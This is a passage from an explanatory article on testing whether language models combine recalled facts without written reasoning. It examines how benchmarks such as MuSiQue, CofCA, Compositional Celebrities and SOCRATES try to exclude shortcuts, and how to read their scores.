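| Who answers, and with what | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with everything | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
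| Model, one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model, text without the question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Model, question without the text | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Model, supporting facts not connected | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

MuSiQue makes it harder, but not impossible, to answer questions without multi-hop reasoning. Trivedi and colleagues repeated the filtering on the finished validation questions, using models trained on the new data, and 21% of the second-hop questions failed the filter.

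Keeping the training and test questions apart had the largest effect. The designers allowed no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph to appear in both. When they split the questions at random instead, the one-paragraph model's score rose from 32.0 to 85.1, and the model given no question scored 69.5. Leaving out the filter for disconnected hops had a smaller effect, raising the one-paragraph score to 59.2. Memorized training data can therefore raise scores more than flaws in the questions do.

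Large language models make such a separation difficult because they have probably read the Wikipedia articles behind these datasets. To address this, *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses passages with altered facts. The researchers had a language model replace names and other key details in 300 Wikipedia passages, translated the results into Chinese and back, and generated new questions with two, three and four hops. People checked the output. Because the facts have changed, a model that answers from memory should get these questions wrong.

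GPT-4 scored 82.3 F1 on ordinary HotpotQA questions and 62.8 on the altered two-hop ones. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by altering passages taken from HotpotQA. GPT-4's score fell from 78.6 to 70.5 after they replaced the details and to 67.3 after they also reworded the text. Memory could plausibly explain much of that drop, but machine rewriting can also make a passage harder to follow.

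They also asked the single-hop questions separately. On the altered two-hop questions, GPT-4 got the final answer and both single-hop answers right in 36.3% of cases. In another 8.0%, it got the final answer right but at least one single-hop answer wrong. For the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 13.3% and 17.7%, so more than half of its correct final answers came with a wrong single-hop answer. Some of these mismatches may only be differences in wording, since exact matching would mark "Messi" wrong where the answer key has "Lionel Messi".

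### Why the repairs don't carry over to stored facts

The designer of a reading test controls the text and can add a distractor, delete a name or change a fact. In a test of latent reasoning, the facts come from pretraining, so the designer cannot add a misleading document to what a finished model has learned, or remove the articles that mention Scarlett Johansson alongside the United States. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that earlier work on excluding shortcuts dealt with tasks whose training data was fully accessible. The developers of most widely used models don't release their training data, so outsiders cannot separate training and test material as MuSiQue's designers did.

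A latent test has to reverse one of MuSiQue's conditions. A reading test should exclude questions that a model can answer without the text, because the model might have learned the answer in pretraining. A latent test has no text, so it should include only questions whose single-hop facts the model has learned, meaning that M(q1; no text) = a1 and M(q2; no text) = a2. The designer must then rule out that the model has also learned a direct link from the head entity to a2.

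Changing the facts, as in CofCA, doesn't help either unless researchers first train the model on the changed facts, because otherwise it can't recall them. Researchers have done this, but the results raise other problems, which a later section covers. Testers can still delete the head entity from the question, as Biran and colleagues did, but that check misses subject–object shortcuts, which depend on the head entity.

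### Compositional Celebrities

Ofir Press and colleagues tried to avoid remembered answers by choosing unlikely combinations of facts. Their dataset, *Compositional Celebrities* (2023), has 8,693 questions in 17 categories. Each question asks for a fact about the country or year in which a celebrity was born, such as the country's calling code or the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature. The celebrity's country or year of birth and the fact about it are easy to find separately, but few people would have reason to write a sentence connecting an actor to a calling code.

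Khandelwal and Pavlick summarize tests of the GPT-3 family as showing that the models consistently failed to compose facts that they could recall one at a time. This compositionality gap did not close as the models got larger. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* cites this as evidence that the gap persists with scale, and reports the same pattern in GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters, which answered 93% to 94% of single-hop questions but 1% of two-hop questions. However, these GPT-2 models are all very small, and Khandelwal and Pavlick found a narrower gap in larger Llama 3 models, which suggests that size does help.

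The gap that Press and colleagues measured could be too wide or too narrow. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that one correct answer to a single-hop question doesn't show that a model can reliably recall the fact, especially inside a longer question. If it can't, the tester will count a failure of recall as a failure to compose, and the gap will look too wide. Shortcuts make the gap look too narrow.

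How much room there was for shortcuts depends on whether the celebrities and answers really were unlikely to appear together. Press and colleagues had assumed so without counting. Yang and colleagues later searched for each pair in version 1.5 of Dolma, the public text collection that Ju and colleagues had sampled. In 7,415 of the 8,693 questions, or 85.3%, the head entity and the answer appear together in at least one document. (Their table gives 1,728 as the number of remaining questions. The rows add up to 1,278, which is also what subtraction gives, so two digits have evidently changed places.)

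The share varies widely between categories. These are 11 of the 17:

| Answer asked for | Questions | Head entity and answer share a document |
|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 468 | 100% |
| Country's latitude, rounded | 468 | 100% |
| Country's internet domain | 468 | 98.7% |
| US president in birth year | 708 | 98.4% |
| Country's calling code | 468 | 97.4% |
| Country's name in Spanish | 468 | 97.2% |
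| Literature Nobel winner in birth year | 708 | 87.6% |
| Masters champion in birth year | 725 | 81.2% |
| Country's currency symbol | 468 | 76.3% |
| Country's name in Estonian | 468 | 64.3% |
| Country's name in Urdu | 468 | 20.5% |

The assumption was therefore wrong if it meant that the two entities would not appear in the same document. It may still be true that hardly any documents state the composed fact, because a page can contain both an actor's name and a calling code without connecting them.

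### Does a shared document mean a shortcut?

A single shared document is weak evidence of a useful association. The answer to a latitude question is a short number, which could appear in a long document about an actor as a page number, a price or someone's age. Much of the variation between categories may reflect how common the answer is in English text. That would explain why capitals reach 100% and names written in Urdu only 20.5%.

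Even a meaningful document that mentions both the subject and the answer can support either a shortcut or multi-hop reasoning. An encyclopedia page about 1984 might list Johansson's birth among its events and Jaroslav Seifert as the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. A model trained on that page could link the two names directly. It could also learn that Johansson was born in 1984 and that Seifert won the prize that year, the two facts it needs to compose the answer.

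The GPT-3 results suggest that the 85% figure doesn't measure how often models take shortcuts. If a shared document were enough to produce the right answer, those models should have done well on most of the dataset, but they often failed even when they knew both facts. The figure also can't be applied directly to GPT-3, because Dolma is only a proxy for OpenAI's training data.

Much higher accuracy on the 7,415 questions than on the other 1,278 would not by itself show that a model benefits from co-occurrence, because 802 of the 1,278 (63%) ask for a country's name in Estonian, Japanese, Russian, Spanish or Urdu. A model with poor Urdu would do worse on that set whether or not it used shortcuts elsewhere. A fairer comparison would stay within one category and include only questions whose single-hop facts the model knows. Even that would show only a correlation, whereas Jiang and Bansal changed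 the text and found that the answers changed with it.

The 85% figure may also underestimate the share of exposed questions. Yang and colleagues did not search for every alternative name, and the models' training data may include documents that are not in Dolma. The search also does not cover relation–object shortcuts, which need no shared document. For example, a model that always answers with the American calling code will be right for every American celebrity.

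A test designer may not need to know which of the exposed questions a model actually answers by shortcut, since removing them all only makes the test smaller. Yang and colleagues did this when they built SOCRATES, keeping only questions whose head and answer entities never appeared together in the documents they searched.

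## How is a test built that excludes shortcuts, and what does it still let through?

SOCRATES (the capitals in "ShOrtCut-fRee lATent rEaSoning") has 7,232 test cases, which Yang and colleagues built from Wikidata, the database that also supplied the chains in MQuAKE. The test is meant to exclude answers that a model reaches by first writing down the bridge entity, and answers that it can give from only part of the question. Choosing the questions carefully prevents some answers of the second kind. The rest have to be excluded during scoring, because which questions can be guessed depends on the model.

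### Choosing the relations

Wikidata stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A program can form a two-hop chain from any two facts in which the object of one (the bridge entity) is the subject of the other, but most such chains would make bad test items. Yang and colleagues wanted chains of two well-known facts that hardly anyone would write down together. They found that such chains usually occur when there are many possible bridge entities, many head entities leading to each, and more than a few possible answers.

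Birth years meet these conditions. Thousands of people with Wikidata entries were born in 1984, so there is no reason for an article about that year's Nobel Prize in Literature to mention any particular one. A chain from a novel to its main character to the character's creator does not meet them, because the creator is normally the novelist, whose name is on the cover. Blood type would be a bad choice of answer because it has so few values that a guess will often be right.

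The test also excludes relations that change over time, such as a company's chief executive or a person's spouse, because the right answer would depend on when a model's training data ends. It also excludes relations that often have several values, such as a person's children. The question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" would be excluded for both reasons, since John Lennon married twice.

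Each test case consists of three unfinished sentences, one for each single-hop fact and one for the two-hop chain. For Johansson, one single-hop sentence would stop before her birth year, and the other would start with "In 1984" and stop before the name of the Olympic host country. The two-hop sentence is the one about the Olympics with "1984" replaced by a description of the year. A model that completes both single-hop sentences has therefore already handled nearly all the wording of the two-hop sentence. Unfinished sentences also suit models with only pretraining, which continue a text more naturally than they answer a question. To vary the wording, Yang and colleagues wrote four templates for each fact and picked one of the 16 combinations at random.

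### Removing accidental links

In some chains, a second relation connects the head entity directly to the answer, as Johansson's country of birth does in the Olympics question. Yang and colleagues removed chains in which this second relation is a popular one.

Other head entities, such as "University of Washington", reveal the bridge entity in their names, which leaves the question with only one real hop. The name also causes a problem if the question asks for the country's national anthem, because "Washington" alone often appears near "The Star-Spangled Banner", and a search for the university's full name would miss those documents.

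People's names can give away their country of birth in the same way. Someone who had never heard of Haruki Murakami would still guess Japan. Yang and colleagues used two language models to discard cases where the bridge entity can be guessed from the name. They kept Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, because her name doesn't suggest that country. The check only works if the models' output depends on the name alone and not on facts about the person from the training data, which is difficult with someone so famous.

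About 100,000 candidates remained.

### Searching 4.8 billion documents

The search is the main defence against subject–object shortcuts. Let E1 be the set of names for the head entity and E3 the set of names for the answer, such as "United States" and "US". Ideally, a candidate stays in the test only if

no training sequence contains both a and b, for any a in E1 and any b in E3

A training sequence is the text that a model processes at one time during training. If the head entity has three names and the answer has five, there are 15 pairs to look for, and finding any one pair together in a training sequence removes the candidate.

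Outsiders can't apply this condition to most models, because developers rarely release the training data and almost never say how they cut it into sequences. Yang and colleagues therefore searched whole documents. A sequence is usually a piece of one document, so two names that never share a document can't share a sequence either, and the condition becomes stricter. (This assumes that the training program keeps documents apart. If it packs several short ones into a sequence, unrelated names can end up side by side, though only by accident.)

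They also used a proxy corpus of six public collections: Dolma 1.5 and 1.7, Tulu v2, OSCAR, C4 and OpenWebText. They counted about 4.8 billion unique documents by adding 4,367 million from Dolma 1.5, 432 million from OSCAR and 8 million from OpenWebText, then subtracting the 10 million that Dolma and OSCAR share.

| Stage | Test cases left |
|---|---|
| After choosing relations and removing accidental links | about 100,000 |
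| After removing pairs that share a document | about 32,000 |
| After down-sampling | 7,232 |

The search removed about two thirds of the candidates. Down-sampling, which keeps only some of the cases that passed, made the test smaller but didn't exclude any other kind of shortcut.

The search affected some relations much more than others, and the finished test is very uneven.

| Bridge entity | Test cases | Share | Example of what the question asks for |
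|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | 96.4% | Winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in a person's birth year |
| Country | 166 | 2.3% | National anthem of the country where a university is located |
| University | 58 | 0.8% | Founder of the university that a person attended |
| City | 33 | 0.5% | Year when a person's birth city hosted the Eurovision Song Contest |

The overall score on SOCRATES therefore depends almost entirely on questions about years. A model that recalled all the single-hop facts, answered every country question correctly and failed the rest would score 2.3%. For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend analysing each type of bridge entity separately.

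### Stopping models from writing out the steps

Models trained to follow instructions tend to explain their answers. Given the Johansson sentence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Olympics that year. This is a good answer, but it can't be used to test latent reasoning because it states the intermediate step. Yang and colleagues therefore presented the sentence as a fill-in-the-blank question, with an instruction that discourages written reasoning. They preferred this to showing the model worked examples because the choice of examples can bias the answers.

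Yang and colleagues still have to discard two kinds of answer. A model may list several candidates ("A. United States B. Canada" and so on), so that the right answer appears without the model having chosen it. It may also state the bridge entity before the answer, as in "1984, United States".

Neither measure helps when a model's reasoning is hidden. Some companies' models generate a chain of thought on the company's servers and return only the final answer, and Yang and colleagues say that SOCRATES isn't suitable for those. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests one model with this problem, Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users can't switch off. To work around this, the post starts the model's reply for it, shows it 20 examples, and marks a response wrong if any reasoning is returned with it. There is still a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the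 service didn't return the text.

### Discarding guesses

To find relation–object shortcuts, Yang and colleagues adapted the deletion test from Biran and colleagues. They give the model the full question and two shortened versions. One replaces Johansson's name with "the person". The other omits both the person and the birth, and refers only to "the year".

If the model answers the full question correctly and also gives the right answer to either of these, the test excludes the question from that model's score as guessable.

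Neither version names Johansson, so this check does not detect subject–object shortcuts. SOCRATES relies on the rules about accidental links and the document search to exclude those. It has no equivalent of the prompt "The spouse of Imagine is", which Biran and colleagues used to test for a direct association.

The score for a model is then

latent composability = (R − G − U) / (K − G − U)

where K is the number of cases in which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly, R the number of those in which it also gets the two-hop answer right, and G and U the numbers of those right answers that are guessable or unusable (counting any that are both only once).

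Suppose a model knows both facts in 100 cases and answers 20 of the two-hop questions correctly, but 5 of those 20 are guessable. Excluding those 5 from both counts gives a score of 15/95, or 15.8%, instead of 20%.

The filter removes only successes. Suppose the model answers "the United States" to both shortened prompts, which happens to be right, but answers "Canada" to the full question. That question is just as guessable as the five that the filter removed, but it still counts as a failure. Each exclusion subtracts one from both the numerator and the denominator, so excluding guesses can't raise the score.

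A symmetrical rule would drop every question the model answers correctly from a shortened prompt, whether or not it also answers the full version correctly. If 3 of the 80 failures in the example were guessable, that rule would barely change the score, giving 15/92, or 16.3%. The choice of rule matters more when a model does well on questions with a few popular answers. If it got 80 of 100 questions right and 30 of those 80 were guessable, the SOCRATES rule would give 50/70, or 71.4%. If 5 of the 20 failures were guessable too, the symmetrical rule would give 50/65, or 76.9%.

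Scores are also hard to compare across models, because each model is scored on a different set of cases. A larger model knows more single-hop facts, and the extra ones are likely to be obscure and perhaps harder to combine, so it could score lower than a smaller model while being better at the task. To compare models directly, Yang and colleagues use only the cases in which every model knows both facts and no model's answer is guessable or unusable. They call the result comparative latent composability. This shrinks the sample, since a question that one model guesses is dropped for all of them.

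### Checking the proxy corpus against the web

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a pair absent from the proxy corpus may still have appeared together in a model's training data. As a check, they also searched the whole web with Google, for the country questions only, and removed the questions whose head and answer entities appeared together. The scores of five models fell by an average of 3% in relative terms, which would take a score of 80% to about 78%. If models had been getting these questions right mainly because of documents missing from the proxy corpus, the scores should have fallen much further.

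Concentrating on country questions made sense because the best models of 2024 scored above 80% on them. The same models scored only about 5% on year questions, so missing documents could have inflated those scores by at most a few percentage points.

But this check covers at most 166 questions, and fewer once those with unknown facts are removed. Google also doesn't cover everything that companies train on, such as licensed archives and scanned books, and it may not return every page that contains two given names. The result makes a large error in the country scores unlikely but doesn't verify individual questions.

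The wording of the claim varies between versions of the paper. In an abstract on Google DeepMind's website, titled *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024), Yang, Kassner and colleagues say they measure this ability "as rigorously as possible without access to the actual pretraining data". In the first full version, they say the test excludes pairs that appear together "in pretraining corpora", which a reader could take to mean the models' own corpora. In the version published in the *Findings of ACL* in 2025, they say more accurately that they exclude pairs that "might have co-appeared during training".

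### Undisclosed and synthetic text

Some of the surviving pairs probably share a document in a given model's training data. Suppose the model's corpus matches the proxy in size and kind of text, and a pair is expected to share three documents in a corpus like that. The proxy would still contain no shared documents about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). With 100,000 candidates, some pairs will have survived by chance in this way, and a larger training corpus would contain more shared documents.

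A few documents that the search missed may not matter much, because a subject–object shortcut comes from frequent co-occurrence. In Kang and Choi's results on single facts, performance rose with the co-occurrence count. Requiring zero hits therefore leaves some margin for documents the search couldn't cover.

That margin doesn't help if a developer generates training text by following the same Wikidata chains as the test. A program could write "In the year this actor was born, the Nobel Prize in Literature went to" for thousands of actors and fill in the winners, producing near copies of the test questions. Yang and colleagues say that SOCRATES is unsuitable for a model trained directly on such text. They consider it highly unlikely that the models they tested were trained this way, because those models did badly when they didn't write out the steps and well when they did.

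This argument is reasonable for the year questions but weaker for the country questions, on which the best models did well even without written steps. It also doesn't automatically apply to later models, because it depends on low scores. A model that scored high on everything might have learned to compose facts or trained on the compositions.

Ordinary model output creates a milder version of the problem. Claude's reply to the Johansson sentence contains her name, the year and the answer within two lines. If developers train a new model on such replies, they unintentionally give it documents that contain both the head entity and the answer.

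### Exposure of the test itself

SOCRATES is available to download, so web text collected after its release may include it. A test case listed with its accepted answers puts the head entity and the answer in the same document. If the proxy corpus had included the test, every question would have failed the search.

To limit leakage, Yang and colleagues replaced each head entity with "e1" in their table of example questions. But a figure in the same paper shows a question about the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, along with the answer, "Lupang Hinirang". A model won't learn much from one mention, but it could learn a lot from repeated copies of the whole dataset.

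*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* is more restrictive with a related set of questions, which ask for the sum of two recalled numbers. Its author removed the questions from the public code, left a program that can regenerate them, and asked readers not to post the output.

### Names the search can miss

A list of alternative names is never complete, so the search will miss a document that refers to a person only by surname or by a spelling that Wikidata lacks. Translations are a larger gap, because a Japanese page may write both names in characters that match nothing on the lists. A model trained on more Japanese text than Dolma, which is mostly English, could have learned a link between two entities from such pages and used it when answering in English.

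The Google check reduces this worry a little for country questions because it covers far more pages, but it is still a search for names.

### Associations through something else

The hardest association for any search to find is one that no single document contains. Text about Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation, which is in the Philippines, probably mentions Philippine places, and other text mentions those places alongside the national anthem, "Lupang Hinirang". A model might go from the university's name to a loose cluster of Philippine subjects, and from there to the anthem, although the university and the anthem never appear together.

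This may not count as a shortcut. If the cluster works like the entity "Philippines", so that the model can go from it to the capital or the currency as easily as to the anthem, then the model has done the reasoning the test is meant to measure. If the cluster only makes Philippine-sounding words more likely, the model may produce the anthem because it is the one that fits after "the national anthem is named". A correct answer doesn't distinguish between these cases. The 36 questions that ask for a country's three-digit numeric code are better evidence than those about anthems, because a vague association with the Philippines wouldn't favour one number over another.

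Year questions allow a different partial route. A model may connect an actor with the 1980s without identifying 1984. That decade had three Winter Olympics, in Lake Placid, Sarajevo and Calgary, so a model that used only the decade would pick the right city about a third of the time. The shortened prompts don't detect this, since removing the actor's name also removes the cue to the decade.

SOCRATES has 1,389 questions about the host city of an event such as the Winter Olympics in a person's birth year. If a model got a third of them right by guessing from the person's birth decade, it would answer 463 correctly, or 6.6% of all the year questions. The best models scored about that much on the year questions in 2024. There is no evidence that they guessed this way, but their scores are too low to rule it out. Questions about Nobel laureates are safer because a decade usually has about ten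 laureates to choose from.

### What the filters throw away

A strict search removes many good questions, because the more documents an entity appears in, the more likely it is to share one with any other entity by chance. If names were scattered at random, a head entity that appeared in n documents and an answer that appeared in a fraction f of all documents would share no document with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

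| Head entity appears in | Answer in 1 document per million | Answer in 1 per 10,000 | Answer in 1 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 documents | 99.99% | 99.0% | 36.6% |
| 10,000 documents | 99.0% | 36.8% | almost 0% |
| 1,000,000 documents | 36.8% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

Real names aren't distributed randomly across documents, but the pattern should be similar. The search mostly keeps pairs in which at least one name is rare. A question about Emma Stone and South Korea avoids the obvious shortcuts in the Johansson question, but the search would almost certainly exclude it, because somewhere in 4.8 billion documents there will be a list of film release dates that includes both.

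Excluding shortcuts most affects questions with numeric answers, because the same number can appear in unrelated contexts. A country's numeric code can match a price, a page number or a street address, and founding years appear in all kinds of text. Only 7 questions about the year a university's country was founded remain in the test.

The surviving head entities therefore have to be well known enough for a model to have learned the single-hop fact, but not so well known that they also appear alongside the answer in pretraining text. Models probably recall facts about these entities less reliably than facts about famous ones, so some failures on SOCRATES may be failures of recall, the problem that *Composition Collapse* raises. A model's score may also be lower than it would be on famous entities with the shortcuts removed.

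The guessing filter can also discard questions that a model answered by composing facts. Suppose a model does go from Johansson to 1984 to the United States, but also answers "the United States" when the prompt leaves out her name. Yang and colleagues exclude that question. In the earlier example, all five excluded answers could have been compositions, and the true rate would then be 20% instead of 15.8%. They reply that a tester can't distinguish such cases from guesses by looking at the answers. Excluding them may underestimate a model, but that is the safer error for a test meant to avoid overestimating models.

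### Limiting guesses without discarding answers

When building a dataset, a designer can limit how often guessing succeeds. Zhang and colleagues did this with the Wikidata-style chains they used to train and test their own models. They capped each answer at 20% of the chains for any pair of relations, dropped pairs with fewer than 10 distinct answers, and removed chains that lead back to the head entity. Because of the cap, a model that always gives the most common answer for a pair of relations is right at most 20% of the time.

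*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* sets a tighter limit, under which the most common answer to each type of question should be right less than 5% of the time, and so should the most common intermediate answer. Its questions start from a number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died, and use it to pick out a US state, an element or the winner of an award. The post also avoids descriptions that work almost like names. For example, "the 17th US president" is so often used to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about that president's birthday would effectively have only one hop.

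This design has no corpus search. One of its questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. That number is 43, and George de Hevesy, a pioneer of radioactive tracers, won the 1943 prize. Books on nuclear medicine are likely to mention both him and technetium, so the SOCRATES search would probably exclude the pair. But technetium is more closely linked to other laureates, such as Emilio Segrè, who helped discover it and won the prize in physics, so a model relying on association would be unlikely to choose de Hevesy. The design depends on that kind of judgement about every type of question, whereas a search at least applies the same rule to all of them.

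A designer who knows all the training data can calculate how accurate a shortcut could be, so there is no need to discard questions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* does this for the direct links in its training facts and uses the result, 8.6% (8.7% on a second set of questions), as a baseline for its models' accuracy. A second baseline, for guessing, always gives the most common entity of the right type. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* gets the same kind of control by pretraining models on invented people. Yang and colleagues chose not to use invented facts because they wanted to know how much latent reasoning emerges from ordinary pretraining, and because fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it worse at using its existing knowledge.

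## How do models score when shortcuts are excluded?

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested 41 language models on SOCRATES. Even strong models rarely combined two facts they knew. Latent composability was 8.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 7.6% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write a chain of thought first.

GPT-4o's high score with written steps rules out confusing questions or an answer key full of mistakes as the reason for its low score without them, since either would have made it fail in both conditions. GPT-4o could retrieve both facts from the two-hop wording when it could write down the first before looking for the second, but it mostly couldn't find both before writing anything.

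### The average depends on the mix of questions

The overall scores hide a very large difference between two types of question.

| Model | All questions | Country as bridge | Year as bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The average is close to the year score because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge entity and only 166 have a country. If w is the share of country questions in a test that has only these two types, GPT-4o's score is

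S(w) = 84.5·w + 5.7·(1 − w)

| Share of country questions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3%, as in SOCRATES | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 45.1% | 44.7% |
| 90% | 76.6% | 75.0% |

The first row is very close to the published averages. An exact match isn't expected, because SOCRATES also has a few university and city questions and scores each model only on facts it knows. With an even mix, the same answers from GPT-4o would have scored 45.1%, giving readers a very different idea of what models could do in 2024.

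Neither 7.6% nor 45.1% is the correct figure for latent reasoning in general. The mix of questions in SOCRATES reflects which chains survived the document search, and there is no reason to think it resembles what people ask. The ranking of the two models also depends on the mix, with GPT-4o overtaking Claude once about 34% of the questions are about countries. But there are at most 166 country questions, so the difference between 82.6% and 84.5% is about three answers, which could easily be due to chance.

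### Why countries and not years?

Shortcuts may have survived in the country questions, but the available checks make it unlikely that they explain the whole difference, which would require them to account for nearly all the successes. The Google search for missed documents lowered country scores only slightly. Also, 36 of the 166 questions ask for a country's three-digit numeric code, which a vague association with the country wouldn't supply. If GPT-4o knew both facts in all 166 cases, it must have answered about ten of the numeric questions correctly to reach 84.5%, since the other 130 could have brought its score to 78.3% at most. That argument is weaker if GPT-4o didn't know many of the codes, because those questions would not have counted.

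Years may be harder because they are easy to confuse with adjacent years. Suppose a model has narrowed an actor's birth year to 1983, 1984 or 1985 when it begins to look up the Nobel laureate from that year. It will often pick the wrong laureate, even if it could have settled on 1984 by the time it answered a direct question about the birth year. Countries don't have this problem because they don't form a numerical sequence. If this is the main cause, the wrong answers should often be laureates from adjacent years, which anyone with the models' outputs could check.

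Scores may also depend on when the model recalls the bridge entity. A university's country is relevant to almost anything a text might say about the university, so it is useful for a model to retrieve the country as soon as it reads the name. An actor's birth year is relevant much less often. A model that retrieves the year only when the question requires it may do so too late for the layers that store facts about years to use it. A later section covers Yang and colleagues' search for the bridge entity in the models' internal states.

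Pretraining text could produce the same pattern by giving models more practice with countries. Writers often go from a place to its country and then to the country's language, currency or government. They rarely go from a person to a birth year and then to something else that happened that year. This explanation and the one about timing are hard to separate, because practice may teach a model to retrieve the country early.

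Birth years don't seem to be the whole problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which the prompt contains all the facts: three birth years, and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another. The model has to follow one link and then read off the year. After pretraining on a trillion tokens, transformers with 8 billion parameters got about 50% right, when guessing would give 33.3%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. In this test, though, the bridge is a person and the year is the answer. The models did no better on two-hop questions about other subjects. These small models apparently struggle with a second step of any kind, so their results do little to explain why GPT-4o managed it with countries and not with years.

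Even the low year scores may overstate latent reasoning ability, since a model that guessed from a person's birth decade could score about as high as GPT-4o (5.7%) and Claude (6.7%).

### How much do shortcuts add?

Yang and colleagues also made a shortcut-prone version of the test, on which models scored about three times higher. They changed both the questions and the scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase. It therefore can't establish that two thirds of the successes on an ordinary test come from shortcuts.

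Suppose a model scores 8% on the strict test, and on the shortcut-prone test it knows both facts in 100 cases and answers 24 correctly. If 10 of those 24 are guessable, strict scoring removes them and gives 14/90, or 15.6%, so the scoring accounts for about half of the difference between the tests and the choice of questions for the rest. If only 3 are guessable, the score is 21/97, or 21.6%, and the choice of questions accounts for most of the difference. Scoring both sets of questions both ways would separate the two effects.

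Even then, the two versions would differ in more than whether they allow shortcuts. Pairs of names that appear in the same document tend to include famous people and places. Yang and colleagues did not match the two versions for fame, and models may combine facts better when they know them well.

Some direct evidence suggests that this effect can be large. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* repeats its two-hop test with facts that its author thought more salient, mostly by keeping only the questions that end in a US state or a chemical element. Claude Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, although the change was not meant to make shortcuts easier. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%. The author tentatively attributes this drop to Gemini being unusually good at recalling award winners, which the second set left out.

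The two question sets also need the same mix of bridge entities. By the formula above, GPT-4o's score would triple if the share of country questions rose from 2.3% to about 22%, even if no question in either set allowed a shortcut. A threefold difference therefore combines the effects of several changes. It is good reason to distrust scores from tests without shortcut controls, but dividing those scores by three would not correct them.

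### A model with public training data

OLMo's training data is public, so Yang and colleagues could check the actual training sequences, instead of a proxy corpus, to make sure that the head entity and the answer had not appeared together. They used checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in training) of the 7-billion-parameter version to see whether latent reasoning appeared as pretraining went on.

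OLMo answered 13 of 110 two-hop questions correctly, or 11.8%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 19%. Each model answered a different set of questions, limited to facts it knew, so OLMo's higher score doesn't show that it composes facts better than GPT-4o. A few extra country questions among the 110 would be enough to produce the difference.

Still, these 13 successes are valuable because the usual objection to the proxy corpus, that an undisclosed document might have linked the two entities, doesn't apply. A search for names can still miss a nickname or a translation, and the model could have gone from one entity to the other through loose associations. If neither happened, the most natural explanation is that OLMo recalled two facts it had learned separately and combined them. This suggests that ordinary pretraining can produce some latent multi-hop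 reasoning, but the sample is too small to show how quickly the ability grows or which questions it covers.

### Does one correct answer prove that a model knows a fact?

*Composition Collapse* argues that some failures to compose may be failures to recall, and measures how often the usual single check misses such cases. It required models to correctly answer four wordings of a question about each of 79 dated events, such as the invention of the telephone. The models also had to answer each sub-question separately, which is roughly the standard check. The stricter requirement removed 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the standard check, depending on the model (an appendix gives 14% to 48%). The failure rate on the longer questions fell by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points overall.

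So a single correct answer is weak evidence of stable knowledge, but unstable knowledge explains only part of the failure to compose. The same reasoning limits how much unstable knowledge could have lowered GPT-4o's score on SOCRATES. Suppose 44% of the cases counted for GPT-4o involved facts it didn't stably know, and it failed all of them. Removing them would raise its score from 7.6% to 7.6/0.56, or 13.6%. Even in this worst case, GPT-4o would fail more than 86% of the remaining questions, and its knowledge is probably more stable than that of the models with 7 to 13 billion parameters in *Composition Collapse*.

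The study is less useful as a measure of latent reasoning because its prompt let models write one to four sentences of reasoning before they answered. The study's two-fact questions also have no bridge entity. A model can decide whether penicillin or the end of the First World War came first by recalling the two dates in either order and comparing them.

On those questions, three models with nearly equal factual stability (88% to 90%) had very different failure rates. Qwen3-8B failed 0% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 12.0% and DeepHermes 3 47.4%. The paper attributes much of this difference to how developers trained the models after pretraining. However, the Qwen2.5 and DeepHermes figures come from only 25 and 19 questions. DeepHermes also did about as well as guessing would on questions with two possible answers. On a larger set of 360 short questions, the three models' failure rates were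 much closer together, at 0%, 10.8% and 16.4% respectively.

A model can also fail the stability check for reasons other than missing knowledge. Llama 3 8B, before any instruction training, had a stability of 0.0%, and two similar models scored 5.1% and 14.2%. The paper concludes that these models lack the knowledge. It seems more likely that they often failed to follow the prompt, which required an answer inside special tags. A model of that size has almost certainly learned the date of the moon landing. SOCRATES avoids this problem by giving models unfinished sentences to complete.

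The automatic grader makes some mistakes. A person who rechecked 225 of its decisions agreed with 89% of the answers it had marked correct, but found that it had accepted only about 56% of the answers that should have been marked correct. The sample deliberately included many disputable cases, so the grader was probably more accurate overall. Its mistakes would still make facts look less stable and failures more common than they were.

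### Open models in 2026

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) used Wikidata chains to test much newer models with their reasoning switched off. The benchmark has 200 chains of each length from one to six hops, built from 30 single-valued relations, such as director, founder or birth year. As in SOCRATES, a chain counts only if the model correctly answers the question about each of its facts.

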